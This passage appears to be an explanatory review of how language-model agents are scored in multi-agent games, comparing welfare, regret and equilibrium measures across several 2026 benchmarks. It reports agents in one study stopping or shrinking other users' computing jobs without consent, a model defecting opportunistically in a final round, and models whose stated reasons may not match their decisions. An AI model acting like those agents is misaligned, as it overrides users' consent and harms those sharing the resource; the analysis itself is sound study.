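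The tested agents are the majority in some tests and the minority in others, and this can change which behaviour scores best. Suppose four players each play one round of the prisoner's dilemma against each of the others, and the background agents always cooperate.

| Number of tested agents | Their average if they defect | Their average if they cooperate | Total for all four if they defect | Total for all four if they cooperate |
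|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 4.2 | 7.2 |

Cooperation ranks higher by total welfare in every row. Defection ranks higher by the tested agents' average when there are one or two of them, because they gain more from exploiting the background agents than they lose to each other. When there are three, they mostly meet each other, and cooperation ranks higher. Defection would be less profitable if the background agents retaliated in later rounds.

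### Cooperative behaviour and welfare in language models

*M3-BENCH* scores language models from 0 to 100 on their behaviour, the reasons they give and their messages to other players. Fixed formulas calculate the behaviour score from actions and payoffs, while another language model rates the reasons and messages. The benchmark tested 11 models and 50 people in 24 games.

The behaviour score combines welfare with other measures, so the main results do not rank models by welfare alone. In the volunteer's dilemma, for example, a quarter of the score depends on how often players volunteer and another quarter on group welfare. Each of the five players gets 8 if at least one of them volunteers and nothing if nobody does, but every volunteer loses 3. The two measures can therefore conflict, because each volunteer after the first raises the volunteering rate but lowers group welfare.

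| Volunteers | Share of players who volunteer | Total payoff | Share of the best total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 20% | 37 | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 25 | 68% |

A group in which everyone volunteers looks most cooperative but wastes 12 points. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), which studies language models that break public promises, uses a third measure for this game: whether anyone volunteered. One volunteer and five volunteers both get the full score. The paper uses measures like this to classify a broken promise as helpful or harmful to the group. If two players promise to volunteer and one backs out, this measure of welfare stays the same, but the total payoff in the game above rises from 34 to 37.

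The choice between the standard welfare functions may matter less than the choice between welfare and equilibrium. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a safety test for language models based on six kinds of game, finds that the sum, the minimum and the product select the same best outcomes in 90% of its scenarios. All the exceptions come from Chicken, where mutual cooperation often has the same sum as an outcome in which one player gives way. Scoring a model by how often it plays a Nash equilibrium gives different results from welfare scoring in both Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma. How far the welfare functions agree depends on the games, and in Bach or Stravinsky the sum and the minimum select different concerts.

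The rankings in *M3-BENCH* vary most between its three scores. The next table shows results for its hardest games, which involve hidden information. The ranks in brackets are among the 11 models and the human group.

| Player | Behaviour | Reasons | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86.2 (1) | 85.8 (4) | 83.7 (3) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.5 (2) | 84.7 (5) | 86.8 (1) |
| GPT-5 pro | 82.2 (4) | 92.0 (2) | 66.8 (9) |
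| People | 80.7 (6) | 77.5 (9) | 84.7 (2) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 78.2 (8) | 94.0 (1) | 58.0 (12) |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale has the best score for its reasons and the worst for its messages. The three scores cover the same episodes, so differences in partners or games can't explain the gap. But the reasons are the model's own account of its decisions and may not match how it made them.

The overall ranking is more stable than these columns suggest. Using the behaviour score alone, or changing the weights in three other ways, gives rankings that have the same top three models and correlate with the original at 0.85 to 0.93. A correlation of 0.85 means that about four of the 55 pairs formed by the 11 models change order.

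### Three criteria, three winners

Using regret as the criterion can change how an agent is judged, as one episode in *M3-BENCH* shows. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the model Kimi-K2-Thinking cooperated with GPT-5.1 for nine rounds and defected in the last. Its behaviour score fell from 93 in the middle rounds to 12 in the last, and *M3-BENCH* describes the defection as opportunism.

In this game, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The table compares Kimi's pattern of play with two simpler ones when the partner plays tit-for-tat. The last column gives policy regret, with the best possible strategy against tit-for-tat as the benchmark.

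| Model's play | Own payoff | Total payoff | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 60 | 20 | 2 |
| Defect only in the last round | 32 | 59 | 18 | 0 |
| Always defect | 14 | 23 | 0 | 18 |

The agent that always cooperates ranks first on welfare, the one that always defects ranks first on external regret, and the one that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the last ranks first on policy regret. That last-round defection lowers welfare by only 1 point out of 60, but *M3-BENCH* marks it down because it may show that the model is less trustworthy than its earlier cooperation suggested.

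### Measured regret

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) measured the external regret of language models in repeated games and in tasks where the losses from each choice change over time. In many of these settings, total regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, so average regret per round shrank. This result is weaker than consistency, which has to hold against every partner.

Few studies rank the same language models by both regret and welfare. But in tests based on the prisoner's dilemma, the models that cooperate most must have high external regret, because every round of cooperation adds to it.

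Some recent papers report a "regret" that gives no information beyond the payoffs. *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026) studies groups of language models that repeatedly choose among options with unknown average rewards, either alone or with access to what others are doing. It measures regret against the reward from the best option, which is the same for all agents in a given environment. Regret is therefore a constant minus reward, and the paper notes that the two are not independent results. Groups of GPT-OSS-20B agents did worse on both measures with social access than alone, and they settled on a narrower set of options.

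*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) instead reports how much less each method earned than agents that acted at random. The regret benchmarks cancel out in this comparison, leaving only the difference in payoffs. The resulting ranking can be the opposite of one based on external regret. Against tit-for-tat in the standard prisoner's dilemma, a random player averages 0.45 a round. Always cooperating earns 0.15 more than that and always defecting earns 0.25 less, so cooperation ranks first by this measure, whereas defection would rank first by external regret.

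### One agent for everyone or one for each user

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tests whether people who share a resource are better served by one agent for everyone or by a separate agent for each person. In the main comparison, the separate agents can message each other. The experiments cover up to five language models in 77 scenarios across four settings.

| Setting | Measure | Claude Opus 5: one agent | Claude Opus 5: team | Claude Sonnet 5: one agent | Claude Sonnet 5: team |
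|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Full clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, agents arrange group orders and bookings, and the measure is whether the result meets one user's special request. The single agent met the request about twice as often as the team. The first two measures are welfare scores that weight each job by its importance, but this one depends on a single person's request, so it could improve while everyone else did worse.

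The researchers chose the job values themselves, so they checked whether other values in the same order would change the result. In the computing setting, they compared a single agent with a team 122 times across the five models, and the single agent won 102 times. Replacing each value with its rank changed the winner in only one comparison.

Other criteria do change how the models compare. In the computing setting, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times on average, and Opus 5 never did. Yet episodes with such takeovers usually scored higher than other episodes of the same scenario. A score based only on total value would therefore tend to favour behaviour that the affected users would probably object to. (A Claude model judged whether users' agents had consented, and Paliskara and colleagues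 did not check its judgements against those of people.)

They also used the Jain index to measure how evenly the benefits were spread among users. The index is the square of the users' total divided by the number of users times the sum of their squared results. With four users, it is 1 if they all do equally well and 0.25 if only one gets anything. Opus 5 teams had more even results than teams of Sonnet 5 or the GPT models. But the index doesn't measure how much the users get, so four users who each achieve 10% of their goals score the same as four who achieve all of them.

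Whether messages help depends on the setting. When sharing a computing budget, Opus 5 teams reached 30% of the best value with messages and 7% without. At the clinic, they scored 70% with messages and 81% without, in the episodes that both kinds of team ran. The two settings use different measures, but the reversal seems more likely to come from the clinic's shared patient notes, which let agents exchange information without messages.

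Instructions can also reverse the main result. Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic agents to insist on same-day bookings, act on information from other callers and book before ending a call. With these instructions, the Opus 5 team's success rate rose from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%, so the original gap does not show that separate agents must do worse.

The study does not measure regret, but some of its results suggest that the teams' problem differs from the prisoner's dilemma. As the computing teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. An agent that never acts probably gets little done for its own user, so it would have high regret and contribute to low welfare.
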